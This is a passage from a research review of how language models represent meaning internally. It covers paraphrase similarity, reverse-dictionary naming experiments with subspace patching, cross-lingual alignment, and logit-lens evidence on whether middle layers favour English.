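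Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover each token from its own hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and dropped towards the middle half of the network. It then partly recovered before falling again near the output. So the exact token is hardest to recover in roughly the same layers where distractors with similar wording cause the most failures.

The two tests measure different things, so their results need not conflict. The probe has to identify one token among the whole vocabulary, while the distance test compares summaries of whole sentences. The state at "inside" could lose the details that distinguish that word from similar tokens while the sentence still resembled any other sentence about a parked motorcycle and a building. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the middle layers suppress surface form before they have fully organised the meaning.

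*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* gives more support to the idea that the middle layers represent paraphrases similarly. It compared English sentences with their paraphrases using a measure on which random pairs scored 0 at every layer. The similarity of paraphrases dropped clearly only at the last layer, which agrees with the theoretical argument that final states must differ wherever predictions do. Removing an estimated meaning component from the states greatly reduced the similarity, especially in the middle layers. These findings are compatible with the less favourable ones, because a paraphrase can be much closer than a random sentence and still be further away than a sentence with nearly the same words.

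Overlap in wording also matters when researchers edit a model. Rizwan and colleagues changed individual facts stored in a model's weights and checked its answers to unrelated prompts. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edited fact and for 49.3% of those worded differently. The difference is modest, but it suggests that similar wording affects the model's computation as well as its similarity scores.

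None of these tests compared a single word with a definition phrase. Their sentences have many words in common, and some of the failures come from a distractor that repeats most of the original sentence. Neither "adult female human" nor "adult male human" repeats the word "woman", so choosing between them might be easier.

### How much of a state comes from the word

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a hidden state comes from the word at that position and how much from the text before it. They collected words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and averaged the hidden states of each word in each class. They then split each average into four parts:

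*M*(*i*, *c*) = *μ* + *α*(*i*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*i*, *c*).

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *α*(*i*) is the part word *i* has in both classes, *β*(*c*) is the part all words in class *c* share, and *γ*(*i*, *c*) is the part specific to word *i* in class *c*. Differences between uses of the same word in the same class come from the context.

The researchers applied this to six small models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, using 78 words that occur as both noun and verb and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. At the deepest layer, the word itself accounted for 19 to 38% of the variation in a token's state, its grammatical class for 1 to 3%, the combination of word and class for 2 to 8%, and the context for the remaining 56 to 72%. Within each family, the word's share was smaller in larger models, but the models are too few and too small to show whether this continues in models of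 current size.

These figures imply a rough upper limit on the similarity of paraphrases in different sentences. If context accounts for 56 to 72% of the variation, two uses of the same word in the same class have only the other 28 to 44% in common. After centering, their average cosine should therefore be about 0.28 to 0.44. A score of 0.3 between "woman" in one sentence and "adult female human" in another might then be about as high as the score between two uses of "woman" in different sentences. Scores within the same sentence could be much higher, but some of the similarity would come from the shared context. A test should therefore also score the same word in different contexts and unrelated words in the same context.

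Averaging a word's representations over many sentences also reduces the effect of context. If context accounts for 70% of the variation in one use of a word, averaging 50 independent uses reduces context's share to about 4%. The average then mostly reflects the word, although it can mix different senses, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money.

The influence of the word itself generally weakens with depth. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a cosine-based measure of lexical identity that falls from 0.735 at layer 0 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to 0.290 at layer 11. In LLaMA-2-13B, the measure starts above 0.9 and also declines. But deeper layers do not necessarily carry less of the wording. In ELECTRA, a model that processes text in both directions, the measure fell to 0.250 halfway through and rose to 0.542 by layer 11.

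### Which layers carry word meaning

Researchers have located word meaning at different depths. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the layers of Llama 2 distinguish the senses of a word in different sentences. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), they found that information about a word's sense peaks around layers 6 to 8 of 32. In models that read in both directions, later layers are usually more informative.

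Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, examined 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is and how early in life people learn it. Most of the properties came from human ratings or reaction times. They trained linear probes to predict each property from the hidden states of ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, and scored each probe by how much better it did than one trained on shuffled values. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model. Scores for frequency and other facts about a word's use tended to peak in earlier layers than scores for concreteness and emotional tone. If this order also holds for phrases, the rarity of "adult female human" should separate it from "woman" most strongly in the earlier layers.

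The results also depended on how the researchers obtained the states. Tikhomirova and Wulff entered each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word...?", and in 50 natural sentences, averaging the word's states across the sentences. Both kinds of context gave better predictions than the isolated word, and averaging worked best. Predictions from isolated words also tended to peak later. Many experiments on paraphrases enter the expressions without context, which this result suggests is the least informative choice.

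Schiekiera and colleagues found an equally large effect with RSA. They repeatedly gave eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters a noun and 16 candidates, and had them choose the two candidates closest to it in meaning. They then correlated the pattern of similarities in these choices with that in the hidden states. The match was best at about 30% of the network's depth with prompts that focused on the word, and at about 72% with states averaged over 50 sentences. A claim that paraphrases converge at a certain layer therefore needs to specify the prompt as well as the model.

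### Similarity, use and topic

The average correlation in that experiment was 0.43, compared with 0.18 when the models produced free associations instead. So the similarity of the states is related to the models' choices. But, as Schiekiera and colleagues point out, a correlation cannot show that particular features of the states cause those choices.

A model's states for two inputs can be similar and still lead to different predictions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) traced ambiguous words through three models, from GPT-2 to one with 32 billion parameters. The states for two senses of a word were most distinct in the middle layers and became more similar again in late layers, but the next-token predictions differed most in the final layers. Copying states between runs confirmed that the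 small remaining differences determined the output. The study tested one word with two meanings, the reverse of a paraphrase, but a high similarity score between paraphrases in a late layer could also hide differences that affect the output.

A low similarity score is equally inconclusive. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) used pairs of sentences with matched word overlap and found that models were much better at identifying shared meaning when they processed both sentences together than the sentences' separate vectors would suggest. The gap appeared in several types of model and persisted when the researchers substituted invented words. When both texts are in the prompt, the attention steps can compare them piece by piece. A model might therefore correctly identify "woman" and "adult female human" as having the same meaning, even though its internal states for the two are quite different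 when it processes them separately.

A shared topic can also raise a similarity score, and not every baseline rules this out. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compared "red ball" with rewordings such as "color of ball is red", and used "color of door is green" as a baseline. The baseline changes both the object and the colour, so a model could pass just because the rewording also mentions a ball. "Color of ball is green" would be a harder baseline because it changes only the colour.

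*Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) controlled for wording in another way. It compared the idiom "a piece of cake" with "That was easy" in Google's Gemma 2. As a baseline, it used versions of the idiom with one word replaced by a similar one, which kept the literal meaning almost the same but destroyed the figurative one. By layer 4, the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with "That was easy", while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. Neither shared words nor the literal topic of food can explain this gap. The idiom might still be closer only because both are common remarks about how difficult something is. Comparing the idiom with "That was hard" would test this, since that sentence has the same topic and form as "That was easy" but the opposite meaning.

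## Experiments in which a model infers a word from its description

The similarity studies rarely use definition phrases, but the reverse-dictionary task depends on them. In this task, a model reads a description and has to produce the matching word. The prompt begins with worked examples, called demonstrations, each with a description, an arrow and a word, such as "a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele". It ends with a new description and an arrow, such as "Earth's natural satellite ⇒", which the model should complete with "moon".

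Some of the descriptions are much like "adult female human", such as "dried grape" for "raisin" in one demonstration. Correct answers alone do not show whether the phrase and the word share a representation, so researchers have also examined the hidden state at the final arrow, where the model is about to produce the word.

### How often models find the word

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave the task to 15 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The most accurate, LLaMA2-13B, named 78.3% of objects correctly after 24 demonstrations. It named 57.2% correctly with no demonstrations and the words "can be called as" in place of the arrow in the prompt. It also named 74% of a separate set of 200 words from human-written descriptions, compared with 43% for an older model trained for this task.

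In their 2025 study, Xu and colleagues tested LLaMA3-70B on descriptions of 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS database. An answer counted as correct only if it was the exact word or a listed synonym. Accuracy rose from 79.5% with one demonstration to 89.5% with 24, and hardly changed with more. The 66 other models they tested showed the same trend, and larger models generally did better.

To test whether the model was just copying from the prompt, the researchers added a misleading demonstration that paired the query's description with a wrong label, such as a random capital letter, a random string or an unrelated word. When this was the only demonstration, LLaMA3-70B repeated the wrong label. With more correct demonstrations for other objects, it gradually switched to the right word. The smaller LLaMA3-8B had more trouble, especially with letters and random strings, and never got back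 to its normal accuracy.

The larger model was therefore doing more than matching text within the prompt, but it might still have memorised definitions from its training text. Its results on reworded descriptions make memorisation less likely. GPT-3.5 wrote three more descriptions of each object, and LLaMA3-70B answered 83.0% of these correctly, about six percentage points below its accuracy on the original descriptions. The researchers compared only the model's answers to these paraphrases, not its hidden states. Accuracy was lower, at 71.6%, on 21,402 concepts from the lexical database WordNet, which include verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns.

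The task also requires only limited understanding of whole phrases. When the researchers shuffled the words of each description, LLaMA3-70B still answered 77.5% correctly, a drop of 12 points. A shuffled description of a ukulele might read "four guitar a having strings small", from which the answer is easy to guess. Word order therefore helps, but the model could name most objects from the individual words.

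### Agreement between demonstration contexts

Xu and colleagues also recorded the state at the final arrow in the second-to-last layer of LLaMA3-70B. They used RSA to compare the pattern of similarity among states after 120 demonstrations with the patterns after fewer demonstrations. The correlation was 0.80 for one demonstration and 0.97 for 24. They conclude that the model forms a structure of concepts that does not depend on context.

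"Context" here means the demonstrations. Each object had the same description in every condition, so the result shows that the pattern of states for a fixed set of descriptions becomes stable once the model has seen enough demonstrations. It does not show that another description of the moon, or the word "moon" itself, would produce a similar state.

Agreement with the reference also correlated with naming accuracy, at 0.976. However, both rise with the number of demonstrations and level off at about 24, so they would correlate strongly even if neither depended on the other. Models that named objects well also had similar patterns to one another, but this similarity between models does not show convergence within a single model.

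The states contain a lot of information about meaning. The similarities between them correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of how similar two concepts are, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors. The model could have got this information by understanding the description, but the states would also contain it if they only represented the word the model was about to produce.

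### Finding a shared subspace

A stable pattern in the model's internal states might not affect its answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* by changing those states. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and correctly named 88.0% of the objects after 24 demonstrations.

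They first collected the states at the final arrow in every layer. For each layer, they found the main directions along which the states of different concepts vary, keeping enough to account for 95% of the variance. These directions changed quickly from one layer to the next in the early layers, but stayed much the same from about layers 36 to 40 onwards.

The next step was to isolate what the later layers have in common. Let *X*ₗ be a table with one row per concept, containing its centered state at layer *l*. A method called generalized canonical correlation analysis looks for a single table *G*, and a set of directions *W*ₗ for each layer, that minimise

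Σₗ ‖*G* − *X*ₗ*W*ₗ‖², with *G*ᵀ*G* = *I*.

Each *W*ₗ picks out the part of layer *l* that best reproduces *G*. The condition on *G* rules out the trivial solution in which everything is zero. The directions in *W*ₗ span the shared subspace at that layer.

To decide how many dimensions to keep, the researchers shuffled the concepts separately in each layer, so that a row no longer referred to the same concept in every layer. They kept the dimensions that were more consistent across layers than those in the shuffled data. For layers 38 to 79, this left about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions.

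### Changing the states inside the subspace

The researchers then ran the model on a correct prompt and on a corrupted one, in which mismatched text of the same length replaced part of the original. They copied only the part of the state inside the subspace from the correct run into the corrupted run:

*h*(patched) = *h*(corrupted) + *P*(*h*(correct) − *h*(corrupted)),

where *P* is the projection onto the subspace. The score is the share of the lost log-probability of the correct word that this restores. For example, suppose corruption lowers the log-probability from −0.2 to −8.2 and patching raises it to −1.0. The patch has then restored 7.2 of the 8 units lost, or 90%, and the probability has gone from 0.82 to 0.0003 and back up to 0.37. So a recovery of 90% in log-probability can still leave the word less than half as likely as before.

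With 24 demonstrations, the best layers gave these results:

| Corrupted part of the prompt | Log-probability restored | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the demonstrations | 90.9% | about 40 |
| Words in the demonstrations | 87.8% | about 40 |
| The description in the query | 98.2% | about 42 |

For the query, patching still restored 82.2% at layer 78. The effect then dropped sharply in the last layer, which the researchers interpret as a switch from abstract processing to producing a particular word.

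Two other interventions tested whether the subspace is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Removing it from the state lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 around layers 44–45 and 77–78, which cut the word's probability to about a third. The model could still often find the word, so some of the necessary information must lie outside the subspace. Keeping only the subspace left performance almost unchanged in most layers but lowered it in the last few.

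In a fourth experiment, the researchers moved a difference between two concepts from one set of demonstrations to another. For example, they subtracted the state for a raisin from the state for the moon in the first set, rotated the result to fit the second set's subspace, using a rotation learned from other concepts, and added it to the state for the raisin there. They then measured the change in the log-ratio between the probabilities of "moon" and "raisin". The change averaged 17.1 at layer 44 and 10.4 at layer 78, almost as high as when the difference came from the same set. A change of 17.1 multiplies the odds in favour of "moon" by about 27 million.

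### How much the random subspaces control for

In every experiment, Xu and colleagues repeated the intervention with random subspaces of the same size. In Llama-3.1 70B, these had much smaller effects in the patching, removal and transfer experiments, and keeping only a random subspace of the state preserved much less performance. The model's answers therefore depend on the particular directions the method found.

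A random subspace is a rather lenient control for patching, however. With 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions, it contains on average only 14% of a vector's squared length. After centering, the states of at most 1,854 concepts can differ in at most 1,853 directions, and the fitted subspace keeps 1,180 directions chosen to fit those states, so it very likely contains much of what distinguishes one answer from another. A stricter control would use the 1,180 directions along which the states vary most, without requiring them to be consistent across layers.

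The researchers also tried subspaces of 64 to 2,048 dimensions. The smaller ones restored less of the lost performance but still did better than random subspaces of equal size. Removing even 2,048 random dimensions had little effect. These results support the claim that the chosen directions matter more than random ones, but not the claim that a small, separate part of the state holds the concept.

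The pattern was weaker in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often had effects at least as large as those of the fitted one. Xu and colleagues suggest that small models represent the information more diffusely. The size of the fitted subspace may also offer a simpler explanation. It has about 1,537 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size already covers three quarters of the space.

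### Whether the state reflects only the coming word

All of these interventions changed the state at the arrow, where the model is about to produce the answer. The theory of next-token prediction implies that prompts leading to "moon" will tend to have similar final states there, however the model arrived at the word. Successful patching shows that the state at layer 42 largely determines the answer, but not that it matches the state the model would have after reading "moon".

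Other tasks in the same study strengthen this objection. Xu and colleagues found the same overall pattern when the model had to give the capital of a country or the opposite of a word. "Difficult" and "easy" have opposite meanings, yet the state at the arrow after "difficult" also had a shared subspace that could be patched, removed and transferred. Such a subspace is therefore not evidence that the input and the answer mean the same thing. None of the interventions required the model to produce a different output from the same state, such as the colour of the object. That test would have helped to distinguish a representation of the concept from a representation of the word about to appear.

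As controls, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how well states from several kinds of prompt separated categories such as animals, tools and vehicles. For each object, they checked whether its state was closest to the average state of its own category. They also trained simple classifiers to predict properties such as living under water, and scored the classifiers with F₁, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. The table gives the results for LLaMA2-13B in percent.

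| State | Category accuracy | F₁ score for properties |
|---|---|---|
| At the arrow after a description, with correct demonstrations | 90.4 | 80.7 |
| At the arrow after the word itself, when the task is to copy it | 87.1 | 79.3 |
| At the end of the description, before the arrow | 75.9 | 66.5 |
| At the word, given as input | 70.1 | 76.7 |
| At the arrow after a description, with mismatched demonstrations | 57.6 | 69.3 |

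In the copying task, the model is led to the same next word without seeing a description. If the state at the arrow reflected only the coming word, the first two rows should be equal, and they nearly are. The gap was much wider in some other models, such as LLaMA2-7B, where category accuracy was 89.0% after a description and 44.0% when copying. At least in those models, the state after a description therefore seems to contain more than the identity of the next word. Part of the extra information may come directly from the wording, because many descriptions name a broader category, as "a small guitar" does. Copying a word also doesn't require the model to process its meaning.

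The mismatched demonstrations, which paired each description with an unrelated word, support the objection. After them, LLaMA2-13B almost never named the object in the query correctly (0.1%). Category accuracy fell from 90.4% to 57.6%, even though the query was the same and the researchers read the state at the same position. The word the model is about to output clearly has a large effect on the state. But 57.6% is far above the 6% or so expected from guessing at random among 18 categories, so the state keeps some information about the described object even when the model is about to output a different word.

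The low scores before the arrow and at the word do not show that the model represents meaning poorly there. The researchers used the states that feed into the prediction of the next token. At the end of a description, that token is usually the arrow, which is the same for every object. States from middle layers might have scored higher. The study also scored each set of states against human categories and did not check whether the state for "dried grape" was close to the state for "raisin".

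### Comparing a description with its word directly

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, compared two internal states layer by layer for 200 concrete nouns in three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini). The first was the state at "called", just before the name, in a prompt that gave a description and continued "This object is called". The second was the state at the name's last token in a prompt that had no description, only "This object is called" followed by the name.

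For each description, the study ranked 11 candidate names by similarity. The ten incorrect names were about as familiar to the model as the correct one and had about the same number of tokens. The score was 1 if the correct name came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random ranking averages 0.27. At the best layer, the models scored 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91, and the results were similar with paraphrased descriptions and dictionary definitions.

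These scores are good evidence that the states of descriptions and names converge, even though the model is predicting the name at "called" and whatever follows the name at the name itself. But the candidates were mostly unrelated to the object. A description of a ukulele might match "ukulele" better than "hammer" or "pillow" just because its state indicates a musical instrument. Ranking "ukulele" above "banjo" or "violin" would be a harder test.

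The state at "called" could still resemble the name because the model is already predicting it. To check this, Cárdenas Piepereit applied the logit lens and scored its predictions in the same way as the similarity. The logit lens feeds a state from a middle layer directly into the model's output step to show which words that state makes most likely.

| Model | Similarity, halfway through | Logit lens, halfway through | Similarity, three quarters through | Logit lens, three quarters through |
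|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Similarity was higher than the logit-lens score at both depths. Removing two directions linked to the name, one derived from its input vectors and one from the output vector of its first token, hardly changed the best similarity scores. In Phi-3-mini, the score fell from 0.909 to 0.892. The resemblance is therefore not just a next-word prediction that the output step could decode. The model could still encode its choice of word in other directions in these layers, and neither check would detect this.

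The study also matched objects that a model failed to name with objects that the same model named correctly, using only cases in which the model could pick the right description from four options. If the similarity came entirely from the word the model was about to produce, it should be much lower for the unnamed objects. The scores did not differ significantly in any of the models, and in Phi-3-mini they were 0.63 for unnamed objects and 0.61 for named ones. With only 15 to 34 pairs per model, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

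### Reading the description before any request for a name

The most direct way to avoid the objection is to read the model's states before it has to name anything. Cárdenas Piepereit averaged the states over the tokens of each description, then ranked the paraphrases of all 200 descriptions by their similarity to each original. In these models, the states cannot depend on anything that comes later in the text. The scores for finding the right paraphrase, averaged over the middle layers, were 0.70, 0.84 and 0.86. The same test on the models' fixed input vectors gave 0.29, 0.33 and 0.26, and random ranking would give about 0.03.

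The descriptions and their paraphrases shared very few words, so repeated wording cannot explain these scores. Related words probably contribute, since the input vectors alone do much better than chance, but the layers clearly improve on that result. This is the best evidence here that a model treats two descriptions as equivalent without preparing to output the name. However, the test compares descriptions with each other, not with the word they describe. The descriptions and paraphrases were also written by language models, so they may be more uniform than definitions written by people.

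The evidence that the model uses these representations is weaker. The study copied the single state at "called" into a prompt without a useful description, and the effect depended strongly on the layer. The table shows the rise in the log-probability of the correct name, minus the rise when the copied state came from the description of a closely related object.

| Model | Copied halfway through | Copied three quarters through |
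|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | −0.20 | 4.28 |

Halfway through the network, the state at "called" was no more useful than the state from a related object. It became more useful only in later layers, when the model was closer to producing the name. Copying the states of all the description's tokens worked better at the halfway point, with advantages of 1.3 to 3.9, but this amounts to giving the model the description.

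All of these patching experiments copied the state from a description and tested whether the model would then produce the name. The study did not include the reverse experiment, which would copy the state of "ukulele" into a prompt that asks for a description, so it did not test whether a word and its description are interchangeable in both directions.

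## How similar translations are, and whether the shared space is English

Translations are in some ways a better test of shared meaning than paraphrases in one language. "Flower" and its Chinese translation "花" have no letters in common, so overlap in wording can't raise their similarity, and large collections of translated sentences exist. Most of the evidence compares whole sentences with their translations, and some compares single words with theirs, but none compares a word with a phrase that defines it.

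### Translated sentences in one model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a model's middle layers map different kinds of input, such as English text, Chinese text and code, into one space where inputs with the same meaning lie close together. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which one brain region integrates information from the regions for sight, hearing and other senses. If *s* is an English sentence, *t* its Chinese translation and *u* an unrelated Chinese sentence, the hypothesis predicts that

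sim(*h*(*s*), *h*(*t*)) > sim(*h*(*s*), *h*(*u*)),

where *h* is the hidden state in a middle layer.

The researchers tested this by comparing hidden states at the last token for 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs. They used two models trained mostly on English (Llama-2 and Llama-3), one trained mostly on Chinese (Baichuan-2) and one trained on a more balanced mixture (BLOOM), all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted the average cosine similarity of non-matching pairs from that of the translations. Translations were more similar than non-matching pairs, most clearly in the middle layers, and BLOOM showed the same trend.

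The depth of the peak is less certain than its existence. Plain subtraction, unlike Park and colleagues' correction, doesn't account for how a high baseline leaves less room for a difference, so a lower baseline in the middle layers could produce part of the peak. Random sentences are also a lenient comparison because they usually differ in topic.

Wu and colleagues also compared sums and products written in digits with ones written in English words. "5+3" was most similar to "five plus three", as expected, since the numbers match. But it was also more similar to expressions of equal value, such as "two plus six", than to expressions of a different value. Expressions of equal value are like a word and its definition in that their parts differ but the whole comes to the same thing. However, the second number in each expression had only one digit, so the first numbers of two equal sums can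 differ by at most eight, and some of the similarity may come from the numbers being close in size.

### Models trained on one language each

In a model trained on many languages, similar states could result from shared parameters or from documents that mix languages. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ruled out both causes in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* by comparing models each trained on a single language. Their main experiments used nine models from the Goldfish family, each with 125 million parameters. The models had the same architecture but separate vocabularies and training texts. In a sample of the non-English training text, at most 0.1% of lines were clearly English.

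Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so the cosine similarity between their states would be meaningless. The researchers instead used CKA, which compares how two sets of states are arranged. As a baseline, they shuffled one set so that the items no longer matched. The table shows last-layer results for FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. For the word scores, a program matched words between the two sentences in each pair. The sentence scores use an average over tokens that gives more weight to later ones.

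| Languages | Words, matched | Words, shuffled | Sentences, matched | Sentences, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| English–Arabic | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Over all 36 language pairs, the word scores averaged 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The scores partly reflect context, because the matched words came from translated sentences and so had similar surroundings. CKA rose with the amount of training text and was higher for languages with similar syntax. The effect also appeared in five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, where the sentence score averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18.

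Zhou and colleagues found that a single rotation for each language pair was enough to match most sentences to their translations. They fitted each rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. At the last layer, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. However, the rotated states were still far from their targets. At layer 8, where English–French retrieval was best, the remaining difference was 79 to 93% of the size of the target states in the four language pairs examined. For vectors of equal length, that would be a cosine of only about 0.57 to 0.69.

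The rotated English states also carried information that the German model could use. In a German prompt about the capital of one country, the researchers replaced the states at the country's name with rotated states from the English model for another country. This raised the probability of the second country's capital in 85% of cases. States from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random vectors in about 50%. Any rise counted as a success, even if the new capital did not become the most likely answer. The researchers picked the starting layer that gave the best results, and with a fixed starting layer the rotated states succeeded in 80% of cases.

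Two languages can therefore develop a similar arrangement of meanings without joint training. The most likely reason is that speakers of different languages describe much the same world, so words and sentences relate to one another in similar ways in each language. But because CKA ignores rotations, a high score does not show that a bilingual model would have one arrangement for both languages rather than a separate copy for each. Wu and colleagues' cosines are stronger evidence of a shared arrangement because translations are relatively close together in one model without a fitted rotation.

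### A benchmark that found poor alignment

Gong (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion with 13 multilingual embedding models and four lists of English words with Chinese translations. Let *D*(within) be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between different words of one language, and *D*(between) the average distance between a word and its translation. The score is

*D*(within) / (*D*(within) + *D*(between)).

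The similarity score is 1 if translations have identical directions, and 0.5 if a word is as far from its translation as from another word in its own language.

LaBSE, a Google model trained on translated sentence pairs, averaged about 0.7. mBERT and XLM-R, which were trained only to fill in masked words in about 100 languages, scored much lower, at 0.50 and 0.45. Embedding models built on large language models scored between 0.48 and 0.61. Gong concludes that alignment requires explicit training on translation pairs or on judgements of similar meaning, and that multilingual text alone is not enough.

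The choice of measure can explain much of the conflict with Zhou and colleagues. Suppose that each state has three numbers. The first is always 10, the second is 1 for English and −1 for Chinese, and the third represents the meaning:

- "woman" is (10, 1, 1) and its Chinese translation is (10, −1, 1)
- "teapot" is (10, 1, −1) and its Chinese translation is (10, −1, −1)

The cosine between "woman" and its translation is 100/102, or about 0.98, and so is the cosine between "woman" and "teapot". Gong's score is therefore 0.5, the same as if the model's vectors held no information about which words were translations. CKA first subtracts each language's mean, which removes the second number. Each word then has the same vector as its translation, so CKA is 1, however many words follow the pattern.

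XLM-R's vectors may well have this kind of structure. On Gong's first list, the average distance was 0.0046 between words of one language and 0.0060 between translations. Nearly all the vectors therefore pointed the same way, and a small difference between the languages was enough to push the score below 0.5. For LaBSE, the average distance was 0.379 between words of one language and 0.090 between translations. Subtracting each language's mean from XLM-R's vectors would test this explanation, but the benchmark computes its score without that subtraction.

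The studies also share no models. Gong's masked-word models read in both directions and processed each word in isolation, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models read from left to right and processed words in context. Both results could hold for the same model if ordinary training gives two languages a similar arrangement and training on translation pairs then moves them to the same location. Without that second step, a word and its translation might not be interchangeable, because a later layer might respond to the difference in location even when the arrangement is the same.

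### Decoding a middle layer as if it were the last

If the middle layers of a model do share a space across languages, that space might be neutral or it might be English. Most evidence on this comes from the logit lens, which the naming experiments used as a check. In the formula for next-token probabilities, it replaces the final state with the state *hₗ(x)* at an earlier layer *l* and keeps the output vectors *g(y)*:

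*pₗ(y|x)* = exp(*hₗ(x)·g(y)*) / *Zₗ(x)*,

after the usual normalisation. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers were skipped.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the translation of "fleur". The researchers chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read both probabilities directly. In the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter model, the lens gave an almost uniform distribution up to layer 40. The English word was then the most likely from layer 41 to layer 70, until the Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers. Sentences with a missing word gave a similar pattern.

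Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because the model was trained on so much English. They reject the reading that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because most of the middle-layer state lies in directions that have little effect on the lens. They measured how closely states line up with the output vectors in general, relative to how closely the output vectors line up with one another. This figure stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%.

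An invented example shows how a language-neutral state can decode as English. Each vector has three coordinates. The first represents the concept of a flower, the second represents language (positive for English, negative for Chinese), and the third holds information that the output step ignores. The output vector for "flower" is (1.5, 1, 0) and the one for "花" is (1, −1, 0), so the English word is tied more strongly to the concept. A middle-layer state of (4, 0, 5) has a dot product of 6 with "flower" and 4 with "花". The lens therefore makes "flower" about 7.4 times as likely as "花", even though the state's language coordinate is zero. If later layers change that coordinate to −2, the dot products become 4 and 6 and the odds reverse, so the model produces the Chinese word without ever having represented the English one.

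### The case for an English bias

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the bias goes beyond labels. They had four models write 720 sentences per language and checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the lens at an earlier layer. For Mandarin, where words spelled the same in English cannot inflate the count, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. The English equivalents appeared mostly for nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, they seldom appeared for grammatical words such as articles and prepositions. If a model translated whole sentences from English, they should appear for both kinds of word.

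Schut and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from steering, which, unlike the lens, changes what the model writes. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic. Subtracting the state for "hate" from the state for "love", for example, gives such a vector. Vectors computed from English text generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language would work about equally well in a neutral space. However, English vectors might also work better because the models were trained on more English and compute less noisy states for it. The vectors for one topic in different languages were fairly similar, especially in the early middle layers, but each also had a part specific to its language.

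Results from models with other training mixtures support the view that the decoded language is a label. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2's middle layers decoded as Chinese when the model processed English text. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Yet BLOOM's states for translated sentences were still more similar to each other than the baseline. So a model can have a shared space that doesn't decode as any particular language.

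Other results also do not fit the idea that models work in a single hidden language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that when models reasoned in Japanese, the layers of Qwen-3 contained many Chinese tokens, while those of CAT-Thinking contained mostly Japanese ones. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that models usually answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, and concluded that they also rely on the input language internally. The better answers are weak evidence for this conclusion, because translating a question can lose information. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that the attention heads most important for translation also strongly affect grammatical output within one language, which suggests that translation reuses general mechanisms for reading and writing.

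### How far the logit lens can settle the dispute

*The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out that the lens can be poorly calibrated in middle layers, because training never requires those layers to be readable by the output step. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information they depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, measured how much the answer depends on the method. They applied three methods to the same hidden states:

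- the ordinary logit lens
- a tuned lens, which first applies a map trained to predict the final state from the middle one
- a statistical model of where the states for each language usually lie

When models were asked open-ended questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially clear in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1.

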